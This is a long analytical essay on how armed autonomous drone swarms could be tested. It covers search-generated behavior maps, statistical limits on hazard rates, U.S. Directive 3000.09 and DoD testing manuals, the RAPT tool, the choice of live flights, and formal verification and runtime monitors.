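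A tester can also use a search algorithm to generate the opponent's strategies. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, some of them from the Swiss defense body armasuisse, describe one in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025). It searches for strategies for one side of a conflict, then holds the best of them fixed while it searches for the other side's responses. They ran it on a simulated battle between two groups of 160 units, for 20 rounds of 100,000 battles each. An arms race developed in one of three runs, where the share of one side's stored strategies that targeted the weakest archers rose from 0% to 40%, and the share of the other side's that healed archers rose from 1% to 30%. Neither tactic became common in the other two runs.

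A tester who ran such a search only once could therefore miss a tactic that a second run would reveal. By one measure, about 60% of the strategies in the final rounds were still new, so two million battles had not exhausted the possibilities. In two other games, the two-sided search found stronger solutions than a search with one side held fixed, but covered less of the map. Its simulated enemies could also use only the actions the programmers gave them, whereas a real enemy can invent others.

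Developers can instead narrow the permitted use to the conditions they searched, for example by forbidding launches in high wind or in airspace shared with another swarm. This reduces d only as far as the restrictions work. Suppose 5% of missions would fall outside the tested conditions, the rest follow the test mix, and a check before launch stops 90% of the missions that fall outside. About 0.5% of the missions flown would still be outside the tested conditions, and the limit on the hazard rate would be about 0.0055, or 18 times the limit from testing.

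Conditions can also change after launch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to use a tunnel because the bridge it planned to cross is closed. A swarm can lose drones or radio contact during a mission, and an enemy may cause this deliberately. Runtime assurance could bring the drones home, but only if it can detect the change and flying home is still safe.

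The tester can also repeat the mapping and random sampling as records of real missions come in. The power-grid study similarly recalibrates on a fresh sample from current conditions instead of relying on the old certificate. But each update comes after the missions that made it necessary. A new condition that affects 1% of missions has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100. Changes in outcomes are even harder to spot. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring detected a 2.5% shift in outcomes within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. The records may also be incomplete, because drones that are shot down don't bring back their logs. An enemy who has found a weakness could save it for an important mission, leaving no sign of it in earlier records.

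## What the testing rules for autonomous weapons require

No tester could prove all five premises of the absence claim for a real swarm, and the official rules for autonomous weapons do not require proof. The American rules, which are public, require "sufficient confidence" and let officials decide how much evidence that takes. They also require an analysis of emergent behavior, and a behavior map fits best as part of that analysis.

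### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The twenty armed drones fit this definition if they strike without an operator's approval, even though an operator can recall them.

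The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. In NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official gave a different account, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The difference matters for testing because a person who approved every strike might catch some of the swarm's mistakes. Without that requirement, testing has to catch more of them.

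Testing and training together must give sufficient confidence that:

- the system works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures;
- it completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator;
- it is robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive defines failure broadly, with causes that include software errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. A swarm that masses on decoys has therefore failed, even though the enemy placed them. The directive is chiefly meant to prevent unintended engagements, which include the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, as well as unacceptable collateral damage.

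The directive uses minimizing failures to mean reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. A severity map alone could therefore mislead an official. Drones that never fired would strike no friendly drones and would look excellent on the map, but they would be useless as weapons. The tester also has to show that the swarm does its job.

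The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk or reliability, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for both. Under the 3/n rule, a failure-rate limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many random runs without a failure.

### The armed swarm's hazards under the directive

All four hazards of the armed swarm correspond to something in the directive.

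| Hazard | Matching provision |
|---|---|
| Drones leave the area | Attacks must stay within the intended area |
| Drones mass on a decoy | Decoys are a listed cause of failure |
| Drones strike friendly drones | This is an unintended engagement |
| Drones search after the recall | Attacks must stay within the intended time, and operators need clear procedures for deactivating functions |

The provision on area concerns attacks, not flight paths. A drone that strays 40 meters outside the boundary and returns without firing may not break it, but one that destroys something five meters outside does. A severity score based only on how far a drone strayed would rank the harmless run as worse. The tester should therefore log the position of every target as well as every drone.

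### Unanticipated emergent behavior

The Department of Defense directive requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", whatever process the department uses to buy the weapon. The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. But the directive does not define emergent behavior or specify a method for analyzing it. Testers have to find an unanticipated behavior before they can analyze it, and an illumination search can at least find candidates.

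The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives more detailed instructions. It covers operational testing, which examines a system under realistic conditions of use, and live fire testing, which examines how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. It defines emergent behavior as unexpected patterns that arise from interactions among simple components without being explicitly programmed. This is close to the usual meaning in swarm robotics, except that under the manual's definition, milling would no longer count as emergent once a search had made it familiar.

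The manual requires the test team to document unexpected or emergent behavior. It separately requires testers to characterize emergent behavior "as the AI-enabled or autonomous DoD system learns and changes its behavior". A swarm with a frozen controller does not learn, and one-bit robots mill without any memory, so a developer could argue that the second requirement doesn't apply to such swarms. That would be a weak defense, because the first requirement would still apply and the directive has no such restriction.

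A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, which is one obvious way to train a swarm. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples, because its test procedures are the most mature. The department intends to extend the manual when procedures for the other types mature. The directive requires an analysis of emergent behavior for a swarm trained by reinforcement learning, but until the manual is extended, its procedures do not cover such a swarm.

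### What the manual expects of simulations and test data

Testers must combine the live system with simulation to explore the "operational space", the range of conditions in which the system will operate, and to explore failure states safely. Their plans must also include simulation of infrequent and dangerous conditions. A severity map of a fixed controller serves these purposes. The Department of Defense manual's examples of suitable test methods include fuzz testing, in which software generates random and unexpected inputs. The search that Jung and colleagues ran on four drone-swarm algorithms closely resembles fuzz testing, so a tester would not have to defend an entirely unfamiliar technique.

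Simulation may complement live data but not replace it, and the simulator must pass its own verification, validation and accreditation. That process must focus on how faithfully the simulator represents the system and its environment. Accreditation based on ordinary behavior would not be enough for a behavior map, because Hasselmann and colleagues found that a simulator can be accurate for robots that move at random and still be inaccurate for evolved controllers. Accreditors would need to compare simulation with flight for behaviors that a search had selected.

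The manual requires an independent test dataset that shares nothing with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The same principle should apply to maps of swarm behavior. If the developers search for boundary crossings, find 50 dangerous scenarios and repair the controller until the swarm handles all 50 safely, those scenarios can no longer show how the swarm behaves in situations the controller wasn't tuned for. The testers need to run their own search, with different starting scenarios and preferably a different algorithm, and to draw a new random sample.

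The manual's example criteria for adequate testing include the diversity of the test data, measured by how much they differ from the training data, and how closely the test data match the real operating environment. A map does well on diversity but badly on realism, while the opposite is true of random runs drawn from the expected mix of missions.

Testers must also define the full operational space, collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. The rationale is the difficult part for a swarm. The worst-case guarantee from Shihab and Afrin would serve as a rationale, but only if its assumptions held.

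### Coverage by input conditions

The department's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing defines coverage by input conditions, so filled cells in a map that sorts runs by behavior don't count as coverage. Sorting runs by their conditions comes closer to this definition, though each cell still represents a whole range of conditions.

The guidebook gives the number of possible combinations as "billions to trillions". Nine conditions with ten values each are enough to give a billion combinations, and twelve give a trillion.

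Testers cannot run every combination, so they have to choose which ones to test. The guidebook has entries on automated outlier search, boundary testing and domain randomization, which varies a simulator's settings at random. Outlier search is the closest of these to an illumination search. The guidebook also states that no single method suffices, so a test team that offered only a behavior map, however good, would fall short of the department's advice.

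### New tests after a change

The Department of Defense directive requires that any change made to the system after initial operational testing be tested to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. These tests should use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. They must identify any new "operating state", defined as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system. The department's director of operational test and evaluation can order additional tests for each new state. A change in how the system moves between states may require repeating operational tests on the whole system.

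It isn't obvious what counts as a swarm's operating state. Suppose each of twenty drones can be searching, attacking, returning or out of contact. If the state lists every drone's mode, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible states, but if it only counts how many drones are in each mode, there are 1,771. Neither definition includes whether the drones are flying in a ring or have split into two groups. A software update could therefore give the swarm a new collective behavior without changing any mode or any permitted switch between modes.

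A tester can look for such a behavior by searching the updated swarm and comparing the new map with the old one. Two searches of identical software will fill somewhat different cells by chance, so if the new map contains a boundary crossing that the old one lacks, she should replay that scenario on the old software before concluding that the update caused it.

The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior that appears in service. This can conflict with thorough retesting, because the count of clean runs restarts from zero after a repair. The repair itself may take an afternoon, but a commander who needs it the same evening has to accept a much weaker limit on the hazard rate.

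### Senior review and its waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. In the second review, the officials verify that the system has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions.

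Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do certain defensive systems that work under an operator's supervision and attack only objects, not people. The armed swarm would need it because it searches for targets instead of defending a base or a vehicle.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier approval. The absence claim similarly assumes that the swarm and its conditions stay the same, but the directive doesn't define a substantial difference. Officials should be cautious about small differences, because adding drones alone can change a swarm's flight pattern, as it did in simulations by Verdoucq and colleagues.

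In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and approval requirements. The directive's separate testing requirements still apply, but no senior official has to confirm that the tests were good enough. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of these waivers and on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

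### The order to update the directive

These requirements may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defense secretary) to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year. No update appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can measure a behavior map only against the 2023 text.

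The memorandum gives some indication of what an update might require. It defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions". Random runs from a stated mix of missions can measure this. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive used this definition of robustness, searches over unusual conditions would matter more, but a search that found no failures would be harder to interpret, because conditions outside the intended ones have no natural limit.

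The White House also ordered standardized test methods for national security AI. The methods are due within 120 days and will be reviewed before any publication. Officials will give them whatever classification they think appropriate, so outside researchers may never see some of them.

A new definition of autonomous weapons could matter as much as new test methods. Tan, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), wants officials to update the existing definitions. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, argues for asking how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system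 in its own right. Under that proposal, a swarm's shared software would be reviewed along with the drones that carry it.

### The dispute over speed

The White House blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors developed their own autonomous technology. It argues that AI can protect American forces and make operations precise enough to minimize harm to civilians. A spokesperson quoted in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) said the task force responsible for defenses against drones "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

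Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone programs together. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

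There is a good argument for testing quickly. If a test program takes a year, its decoys and jammers may be out of date when it ends, and the conditions premise may fail for that reason alone. A simulated search that takes days can keep up with these changes much better than a long series of flights. But this is a reason to test faster and more often, and it doesn't justify fielding a swarm with less evidence about whether it strikes its own side.

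Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that officials should deliberate "before we just run head on into it, because bad things could happen". Other senators have tried to write limits into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the annual defense authorization act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The draft's provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier.

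The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement, so the department could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. It also sets testing criteria, but the main one repeats the directive's phrase "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Two other provisions would help people who make or check behavior maps. One would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their target selection, and the other would require the department to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A tester could check whether her search had found the incidents in the repository, which would directly test several premises at once.

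The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons, and its draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang reported in the summer that the draft's path through Congress was uncertain. The House Armed Services Committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The department's budget request would cut the office of the director of operational test and evaluation by two-thirds. With so little money, the office might rely more on simulation because it is cheap, but simulation can't replace the live tests that the rules require.

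### Legal reviews

Outside the United States, the most widely shared rule is a legal one, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no test method, so each state decides what evidence its lawyers need.

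The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding. Reviews must also cover modifications. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) observes, with Ukraine in mind, that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do, which makes it difficult to keep reviewing modifications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a growing number of states and organizations want lethal autonomous weapons regulated or banned, mainly on ethical grounds.

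A behavior map can give a reviewing lawyer specific circumstances to consider. If the armed drones converge on a certain kind of decoy, and civilian vehicles can look the same to their sensors, the lawyer might advise against using the swarm near civilian traffic. But a map can't establish whether an attack would be lawful. One legal test is whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no behavior descriptor measures military advantage.

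### Which requirements a map could address

| Requirement | What a map could contribute | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze unanticipated emergent behavior | Reproducible examples, including some that nobody had listed | Behaviors that the descriptors, search or simulator missed |
| Explore failure states in simulation | The worst run found under each set of conditions | Whether real drones fail in the same way |
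| Test against adaptive adversaries | Tactics found by simulated opponents | Tactics that the simulator does not allow |
| Retest after changes | New behaviors to replay on the old software | Whether the update is free of new hazards |
| Show performance across the full operational space | Runs spread over many conditions | The combinations between and beyond those runs |
| Keep unintended engagements to an acceptable level | Hazards to repair | The rate in service |
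| Ensure human judgment over the use of force | Situations in which an operator would have to act | Whether a real operator would act in time |

The map helps most with the first two requirements, where officials want to know what can go wrong. It helps least with the requirement on acceptable levels, which comes closest to requiring that the weapon be safe. A map that shows no failures doesn't establish that this requirement is met, because the search that produced it doesn't measure how often failures occur. That evidence has to come from random simulated missions and real flights.

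A simulated search cannot meet the requirement for human judgment by itself, because that requirement depends partly on how operators perform. The directive requires controls that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing. A tester could add the operator's reaction time to the conditions in her search, and might find that a recall within five seconds prevents every simulated strike on a friendly drone, while a recall after fifteen seconds does not. She would still have to test real operators to learn whether a tired one with twenty drones on the screen can notice the problem and react within five seconds.

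## How a behavior map could be used in a weapon test program

American military test ranges already have a tool that does part of what a behavior map would do. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) searches thousands of simulated missions for the few worth repeating with a real vehicle. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built it with Defense Department money and tried it on an unmanned underwater vehicle at the Navy's test site in Keyport, Washington.

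### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

RAPT looks for performance boundaries, the term *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) uses for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in what the vehicle does. For example, moving an obstacle slightly can determine whether a vehicle goes around it or hits it. The tool works in six steps.

1. A test engineer lists what can vary between missions, such as the tide or the positions of obstacles, and decides how to score a mission.
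2. The program simulates a batch of missions with the vehicle's decision-making software.
3. It fits a surrogate model, a quick approximation that predicts the score of an untried mission from the scores of similar ones.
4. It simulates more missions where the model expects scores to vary sharply and where it has few earlier runs, then updates the model. This step repeats until the computing budget runs out.
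5. It groups the missions by outcome.
6. It pairs neighboring missions that ended differently and ranks the pairs by how close together they are. The engineer picks field tests from this list.

In a simulation study, the vehicle had to survey three areas, surface in a set zone to transmit data, and return without hitting obstacles or entering a no-go region. The simulations varied eighteen conditions. Mullins submitted a million simulations chosen by RAPT's search, of which about 883,000 gave valid results, and another million spread evenly over the conditions, of which about 850,000 did. The search produced more of the rare outcomes. Compared with the even spread, the share of runs on the most common boundary fell by 20%, and the share on the others grew by at least 50%. But the neighboring pairs were only 4% to 8% closer together. The team had also deliberately made the vehicle poor at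 making decisions so that its results would vary, and a better vehicle would give the search fewer failures to find.

The sea trial took place in November 2017. Mullins generated 150,000 scenarios, of which 123,000 ran successfully in simulation. The range allowed 24 runs in the water, so the team chose five boundary pairs, or ten scenarios. Before going to sea, they simulated 2,000 slight variations of each one. For three of the five pairs, these extra runs revealed adjacent boundaries that the original 123,000 runs had missed.

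At Keyport the tide data had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulated one. In two pairs of scenarios the vehicle still behaved as predicted, although bad weather allowed only one attempt at one of the pairs. In a third, it abandoned a waypoint as predicted but then took a different route. In the other two pairs, both scenarios ended the same way, and the team had to adjust the starting conditions by hand to get different outcomes. The vehicle had no working sonar, so the team replaced physical obstacles with virtual ones. Mullins counts the trial as a success because the simulations, including the 2,000 variations, had shown every behavior that appeared in the water.

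### How RAPT differs from a map of a swarm

RAPT keeps the software fixed and varies the conditions, as a safety search should. But it was built around single vehicles, so it does not address behavior that arises among many drones. It also searches for the boundaries between success and failure, while a severity map keeps the worst run in each cell, which may be far from any boundary.

In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, RAPT's developers Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) argue that runs in the water cost too much to spend on tests whose result is already certain. This makes sense if the simulator is right. But for a weapon, a few flights should go to scenarios where the simulator predicts no trouble, because a surprise there would reveal a hazard that the simulator can't produce.

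The tool shares some limits with behavior maps. Its boundaries depend on the scores the engineer chooses, and adding more scores makes the search less focused. Random variation also blurs the results. When Mullins and colleagues increased the drift in the simulated vehicle's navigation, the boundaries between success and failure widened until they covered the whole range of conditions. Boundaries based on continuous measurements, such as the distance to a waypoint, stayed in place, which is another reason to score a stray drone in meters.

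Samvelyan and colleagues tested the soccer team TiZero with a search that is closer to what a swarm needs, because it kept the worst starting position in every cell. A version that also kept the worst positions, but drew each new one at random instead of altering a stored one, did almost as well at first and then fell behind. Each scenario lasted only 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game. Short scenarios save computing time, but in a swarm they could miss a hazard that develops slowly, such as a drone that keeps searching long after the recall.

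### A program for the armed swarm

A full program for the twenty armed drones might start with a list of hazards, which people outside the development team should write. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), both former heads of the Pentagon's operational test office, warn in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that program offices and contractors sometimes accept a higher risk of failure in the field to save money or time. A team under that pressure might choose a score that hides an awkward hazard. The testers should also ask operators and ground crew, who might add a fifth hazard, such as all twenty drones diving at the landing site. The testers write a severity score for each hazard before they see any results.

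Each map sorts the runs by four conditions: drones lost, radio messages lost, number of decoys, and wind speed. Each condition is divided into five intervals, so a map has 5⁴ = 625 cells. One map for each of the five hazards makes 3,125 cells in all.

The testers can then measure how often their search detects a known hazard. They plant a different fault in each of twenty copies of the controller, such as a drone that ignores every third recall message, and run the full search on every copy. If it finds all twenty, they can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of faults of this kind, because a search with an 86% detection rate would find all twenty only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Under the earlier assumption about simulator bugs, a search that finds no hazards would then score about 0.86 on Good's measure, up from 0.15 for a search that detects a hazard 30% of the time. Planted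 faults may be easier to find than natural ones, since somebody had to think of them. If a search takes 200,000 runs, twenty searches would take about two weeks at the speed that Engebraaten and colleagues achieved, so the testers would do this once for each search method and not after every update.

The testers freeze the controller by recording a digital fingerprint of the software and its settings, including the runtime monitor, and checking that every drone in the live flights carries the same version. Mullins also trained neural networks to imitate a vehicle's software so that simulations would run faster. A tester could use such an imitation to suggest scenarios, but relying on a search that found no failures in it would violate the premise that the simulated and deployed swarms are the same. She has to rerun anything important with the real controller.

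The search varies the conditions and the details of each scenario, including where an opponent puts the decoys. To make the opponent less predictable, the testers can evolve its tactics, as Anne and colleagues did. For each hazard, the program keeps the most severe run in every cell of the map, and the testers replay that run 20 times to check whether the result was a fluke. They run the search once with the runtime monitor on, because they will field the swarm that way, and once with it off, to see which hazards only the monitor prevents.

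The program estimates hazard rates from another 10,000 scenarios, drawn at random from the expected missions. If none of them shows a hazard, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% for each rate. If a hazard appears in three of them, the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 7.75/n, or 0.078%. Hazards found in the search should not be included in this count.

### Choosing the live flights

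Suppose the range can afford 40 flights with dummy weapons.

| Flights | Scenarios | A bad sign for the map |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Severe cells | The hazard does not occur |
| 12 | Six pairs of neighboring cells, one safe and one hazardous | Both scenarios in a pair end the same way |
| 16 | Supposedly safe cells, drawn at random | A hazard occurs |

If a flight in a severe cell doesn't produce the predicted hazard, the prediction may be a false alarm, though the testers should repeat the flight before they dismiss it. If both scenarios in a pair end the same way, as happened twice at Keyport, the simulator may have put the boundary between safe and dangerous conditions in the wrong place. A hazard in a supposedly safe cell is the worst sign, because other cells marked safe may be dangerous too. Even if all 16 flights in safe cells go well, up to 17% of the cells marked safe could still behave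 differently, at 95% confidence.

The Keyport tests suggest two precautions. The testers should simulate 2,000 variations of each of the 24 severe and boundary scenarios before flying it, or 48,000 runs in total. They should also make a few ordinary flights first to measure wind, speed and radio performance, then correct the simulator. At Keyport, errors in tide and speed shifted all the boundaries in a similar way, and Mullins suggests developing an automatic correction for this. The testers should record every correction, because a simulator that needs a new correction at each site may be unreliable somewhere they haven't tested.

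Flights in severe cells also need a way to stop the drones without relying on the swarm's own network. Phillips, Tran and Bradley's *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes an outdoor experiment in which each of eight drones had a second long-range radio that it used only to communicate with the ground.

### Limits and updates

Suppose the search shows that drones leave their area when strong wind and heavy message loss coincide. The developers can add a monitor that turns a drone around at an inner line. A drone that flies at 20 meters per second, checks its position every half second and brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs up to

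20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 50 meters

to stop. With a GPS error of 1.5 meters, the line has to be at least 51.5 meters inside the boundary. A tailwind would lengthen this distance, so the testers search again with the monitor in place. If any drone still crosses the boundary, they move the line.

Some hazards will have no such remedy. If the drones mass on decoys whenever more than eight are present, and the developers can't fix this, the commander needs a rule against launching where the enemy is likely to use that many. The testers should base the rule on something she can observe before launch. If she can't tell how many decoys there are, the swarm may not be fit for that mission.

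After each update, the testers rebuild the map and draw a new random sample. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023), an interface for RAPT funded by the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy already helps engineers see where a software change improved a vehicle's performance and where it didn't. In an emergency, the testers can first replay the 3,125 stored scenarios on the new software, which would take about 15 minutes at the speed Engebraaten and colleagues achieved. The replay would catch old hazards that return but could miss new ones. The testers then repeat the live flights in cells that changed, along with a few random ones.

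### What a report of the map must disclose

An official can't judge a map from the map alone. The testers' report should include:

- the exact versions of the controller, the monitor and the simulator;
- the hazards, scores and descriptors, who chose them, and any change made after the first results;
- the conditions that varied, their ranges, and the known conditions that the search left out;
- physical effects missing from the simulator, such as airflow between drones;
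- the number of runs and repeats, and how many planted faults the search missed;
- the runs that crashed or that the testers threw out, with the reasons;
- every hazard the search found, including repaired ones, with enough data to replay it;
- the mix of missions behind the random sample, its size, and the number of hazards in it;
- the prediction and the result for every live flight, including any scenario that someone adjusted by hand;
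- which results the developers saw, and how many earlier versions failed.

Discarded runs are easy to overlook, but a hazard that occurs only in them will not appear on the map. About 27,000 of the 150,000 Keyport scenarios, or 18%, were missing from the final dataset. Some were impossible, such as those with a no-go area on top of a waypoint, and others failed on the computing cluster. A simulator may well crash most often in extreme situations, such as twenty drones crowded into a small space, where a swarm may also be most dangerous.

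### What other methods add

Three other methods produce evidence that a behavior map can't, and a map can fill some of the gaps in each of them.

| Method | What it adds to a map | What a map adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulated missions | Hazard rates with a stated confidence | Rare hazards that the sample would probably miss |
| Formal verification | Proof for every case that a model allows | Hazards in the full system, including some that nobody specified |
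| Runtime assurance | Protection during the mission, whatever caused the problem | Situations in which the monitor fails or does harm |

Random missions matter most to an official who has to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The search is still worth doing, because those missions may miss a hazard that an enemy could make far more common.

**Formal verification** uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a certain property. Testing a swarm from every possible starting arrangement is impossible, but a proof can cover all of them. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) presents a way to design rules that make simple robots form a chosen pattern by reacting to their neighbors, without communicating or knowing their own positions. It also gives a procedure for proving that the robots will form the pattern from any starting arrangement without colliding or splitting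 up. Checking every state of a large swarm would take too long, so the procedure examines what a single robot can sense and do. This lets it work for a swarm of any size.

No search of a simulated swarm can offer such a guarantee. But these robots are much simpler than the armed drones, which exchange radio messages, carry weapons and face an enemy. For more complicated swarms, a general proof method may not exist. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, show that no program can decide, for every possible algorithm, whether robots that move around a ring at their own pace are safe. The problem is solvable if the robots all move in step. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, face a similar obstacle when the number of robots isn't known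 in advance, though their partial method settled several examples from swarm robotics. This matters for armed swarms because they may lose drones. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, asks whether a property proved for a swarm of a certain size still holds with one robot more or fewer.

Testers can prove properties of parts of the swarm, such as the rules by which drones pass on a recall. Messages may arrive in any order, and even extensive tests can't try every order. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes an AI system that designs rules for computers that must agree with one another. It writes each design in the proof language Lean and tries to prove it safe for every possible order of events. When a proof fails, the system may look for a case in which the design is unsafe. Swarm testers could likewise use a failed proof to decide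 where to search.

A proof covers only the specified property. For example, a proof that every drone stops searching after a recall would not rule out all of them diving at the landing site. A proof holds only for the model, a limit that also applied to the cloakroom robots of Abeywickrama and colleagues.

Phillips and colleagues found that runtime assurance can work outdoors. In their method, each drone repeatedly calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, then broadcasts the box to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones brake and hover. In their outdoor test, the team ordered all eight drones to the same point at the same altitude, and the drones detected the danger and stopped without colliding. Calculating and exchanging the boxes took about half a second, most of it spent on radio communication.

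The flights also showed how a monitor can fail. The drones received only about 60% of the messages they should have, although the simulator had delivered every message without delay or loss. The slowest message took 0.97 seconds to arrive in the first phase of flights and 2.77 seconds in the second, long enough for a drone flying at 10 meters per second to cover almost 28 meters. If drones send a message every half second and messages are lost independently, the chance that a drone receives nothing from a neighbor for four seconds is 0.4⁸, or about one in 1,500. A hill or a jammer can block many messages in a row, so the real risk could be much higher.

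A monitor also changes what a swarm does. At 10 meters per second, the box extends about 40 meters ahead, so two drones flying toward each other would stop about 80 meters apart. Phillips and colleagues' drones then hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear. If jamming blocked that signal, armed drones following this rule might hover over a battlefield until their batteries ran out. A search with the monitor switched on could find this problem before an enemy discovered it.

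### False confidence and tuning to the test

A map with 3,125 cells looks thorough, and a hurried official may take a lack of red cells as a pass. Schmidt and Guertin warn that small modeling errors can produce "rosy outcomes" that prove wrong in combat. Testers could reduce the risk of a misreading by reporting the hazards found, the limit from the random sample, the live flight results and the number of planted faults the search missed, and by leaving out the share of cells filled. But no one appears to have studied how officials read such reports, so it's hard to know whether these precautions would work.

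Developers may also tune the swarm to the scenarios in the map. Samvelyan and colleagues want to use the weaknesses they found to train TiZero further, which is a sensible way to improve a soccer team. If the developers of the armed swarm did the same with the testers' scenarios, those scenarios would no longer count as independent evidence. The testers should describe each hazard to the developers with one example, withhold the rest of the map, and check every repair on thousands of variations that the developers haven't seen.

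Secrecy doesn't solve the problem of repeated attempts. Suppose a controller has a hazard rate of 0.03%. It has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 random runs without a hazard. If the developers make trivial changes and resubmit it until it passes, with a new sample each time, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The testers can guard against this by setting the number of attempts in advance and requiring more clean runs in each. For ten attempts, they can replace the 3/n rule with 5.3/n, which raises the number of clean runs needed for the same limit from 10,000 to about 17,700. They should also report every failed attempt, since a pass on the tenth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

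### Cost and secrecy

The computing is practical if the simulator is fast. The program above needs 520,500 runs: two searches of 200,000 runs each, 62,500 replays, 10,000 random missions and 48,000 variations. At the speed of Engebraaten and colleagues' simulator, that would take about 42 hours. A simulator 100 times slower would take 173 days, or would need 100 times as many processors to finish in 42 hours.

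Building a trustworthy simulator costs much more. According to Schmidt and Guertin, developers of the F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment had to start over after the first design failed, and the simulator became operational only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft. By then, the problems testers found were more expensive to fix. The department's rules already call for simulating dangerous conditions, so a swarm program would need a credible simulator even without a map. This weakens the objection to the map's cost, but the program still has to pay for the simulator and start on it early.

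The live flights are also expensive. Forty flights of twenty drones come to 800 individual drone flights, almost six times the 140 in Phillips and colleagues' whole project. Such tests are still rare in research. Of the 330 swarm papers Phillips and colleagues surveyed, 8% included any outdoor experiment and 1% involved more than three drones. Flying smaller groups would be cheaper, but a swarm of ten can behave differently from a swarm of twenty. RAPT's approach helps because testers can use the search to choose the most informative flights, but they still need random flights to measure how often things go wrong.

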